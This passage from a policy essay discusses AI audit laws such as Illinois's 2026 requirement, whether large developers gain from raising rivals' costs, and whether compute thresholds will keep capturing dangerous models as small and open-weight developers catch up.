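The remaining route is exemption from the rules, which costs a small developer nothing but gives it no safety capacity. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers, starting in January 2028. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, the requirement applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The state can charge those developers for the cost of administering the law.

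A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold is exempt from the audit but must still report serious incidents within 72 hours. This requirement is a sensible minimum because it costs a company little unless an incident occurs, but it provides information only after something has gone wrong.

### Could large developers gain from audit laws?

If a law required every developer to buy the same audit, large companies might welcome it. Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from a measure that increases its own costs if the measure increases its rivals' costs more. The rivals then charge more or sell less, which lets the company raise its own price. This can be profitable from the start, unlike selling at a loss to drive rivals out.

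Oliver Williamson had studied an example in 1968. Large American coal companies were accused of agreeing with the miners' union to impose high wages on the whole industry. Small mines used more labour and fewer machines per ton of coal, so higher wages hurt them more.

In the simplest case, let a be the rise in the large company's average cost and p the rise in the market price. If its sales stay the same, the large company gains when:

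p > a

A $450,000 audit costs 0.009% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $5 billion and 9% for a rival with $5 million. If r is the share of the small rivals' extra cost that ends up in the market price, the large developer gains when r × 9% > 0.009%, so r only has to exceed 0.1%.

The motive is therefore plausible, but the mechanism is slower than the formula suggests. An audit is a fixed cost, so it doesn't make each extra sale more expensive, and small developers might not raise their prices. The large company would gain mainly if some rivals closed or never started.

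Large developers' behaviour only partly fits the theory. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits of developers whose models cost more than $100 million to train. The theory predicts their opposition, because the bill would have burdened these companies and spared their small competitors, but ordinary dislike of regulation would also explain it.

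More recently, large developers have supported rules that exempt small companies, whereas a company trying to burden small rivals would want rules that applied to them. Anthropic backed California's SB 53, according to the Future of Life Institute. That law places its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million and doesn't require an audit. OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation does include audits, and six large companies, but none of their smaller rivals, promised in the White House accord to hire auditors.

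Other motives fit these cases better. A large developer may want one federal rule instead of many state laws, or to reassure the public after a series of incidents. It may also expect stricter rules later if it resists mild ones now.

Laws that exempt small developers can still raise their costs indirectly. Suppose 20 experienced evaluators are available and each of six large developers hires three to meet its obligations. Only two remain for everyone else, and their fees will probably rise. Large customers may also start to expect an audit from every supplier because the leading developers have one. A small developer without an audit could then lose a hospital's business even though the law doesn't require one.

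### Can duties stay limited to the largest developers?

Laws like the one in Illinois address the worry about small competitors well by requiring audits only from developers of the most capable models, who can afford them. This also lets scarce evaluators concentrate on the greatest dangers.

This works only while the most capable models come from the largest companies. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 as an agent. But in the British and American hacking tests, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and Kimi K3 32.2% on writing attacks against a web browser's software, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The British institute had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

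A few months is a short time for a law to rely on. Z.ai and Moonshot are well-funded companies, so their progress doesn't show that a developer with $5 million of revenue will catch up as fast. But anyone can download and modify their models, so a small developer can start from those models.

There is also a theoretical argument that the gap will close. A model by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, summarised in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), compares a leading developer, whose training spending grows by a factor of 3.6 each year, with one that always spends $1,000. Both benefit from better chips, which double the computing a dollar buys about every two years, and from better algorithms, which double the value of that computing about every eight months. Together, these improvements multiply the small developer's effective computing by about four each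 year.

The model measures performance by loss, or how badly an AI model predicts text. Loss falls as computing grows, but by less and less. A simplified version of the gap between the two developers is:

gap = k(S^−α − L^−α)

S and L are the effective compute of the small developer and the leading developer, and k and α are positive constants. The gap between their losses can never exceed kS^−α, which approaches zero as S grows, however fast L grows. Assuming α is 0.15, the gap widens for about three and a half years, peaks at 24% of the loss that compute can remove, and falls to 11% after ten years.

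A small difference in loss could still matter a lot. Gundlach and his colleagues say that their result may not hold in contests where a slight advantage can decide who wins, such as competitive games, or if models learn in new ways from data they generate themselves. Hacking is such a contest, and the best models already learn a lot by practising tasks. The result is therefore a reason to expect small developers to reach today's dangerous abilities, but much weaker evidence about whether they will match the future frontier.

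A fixed compute threshold can miss dangerous models even if AI abilities never advance beyond today's. If algorithms improve at the assumed rate, developers two years from now will need only an eighth of the compute to get the same performance. A model trained with 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations could then be as dangerous as one trained with 10²⁶ today, but the Illinois law would not require its developer to get an audit.

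Lawmakers could have every new model tested cheaply and audit only the developers whose models show dangerous abilities. In a hypothetical case where 500 small developers each need a $10,000 screening test and ten of them then each need a $450,000 audit, the total is $9.5 million, compared with $225 million to audit all 500. The saving depends on a screening test that rarely misses a dangerous model. Open-weight models need especially careful tests because users may later retrain them to do things they could not do when tested.
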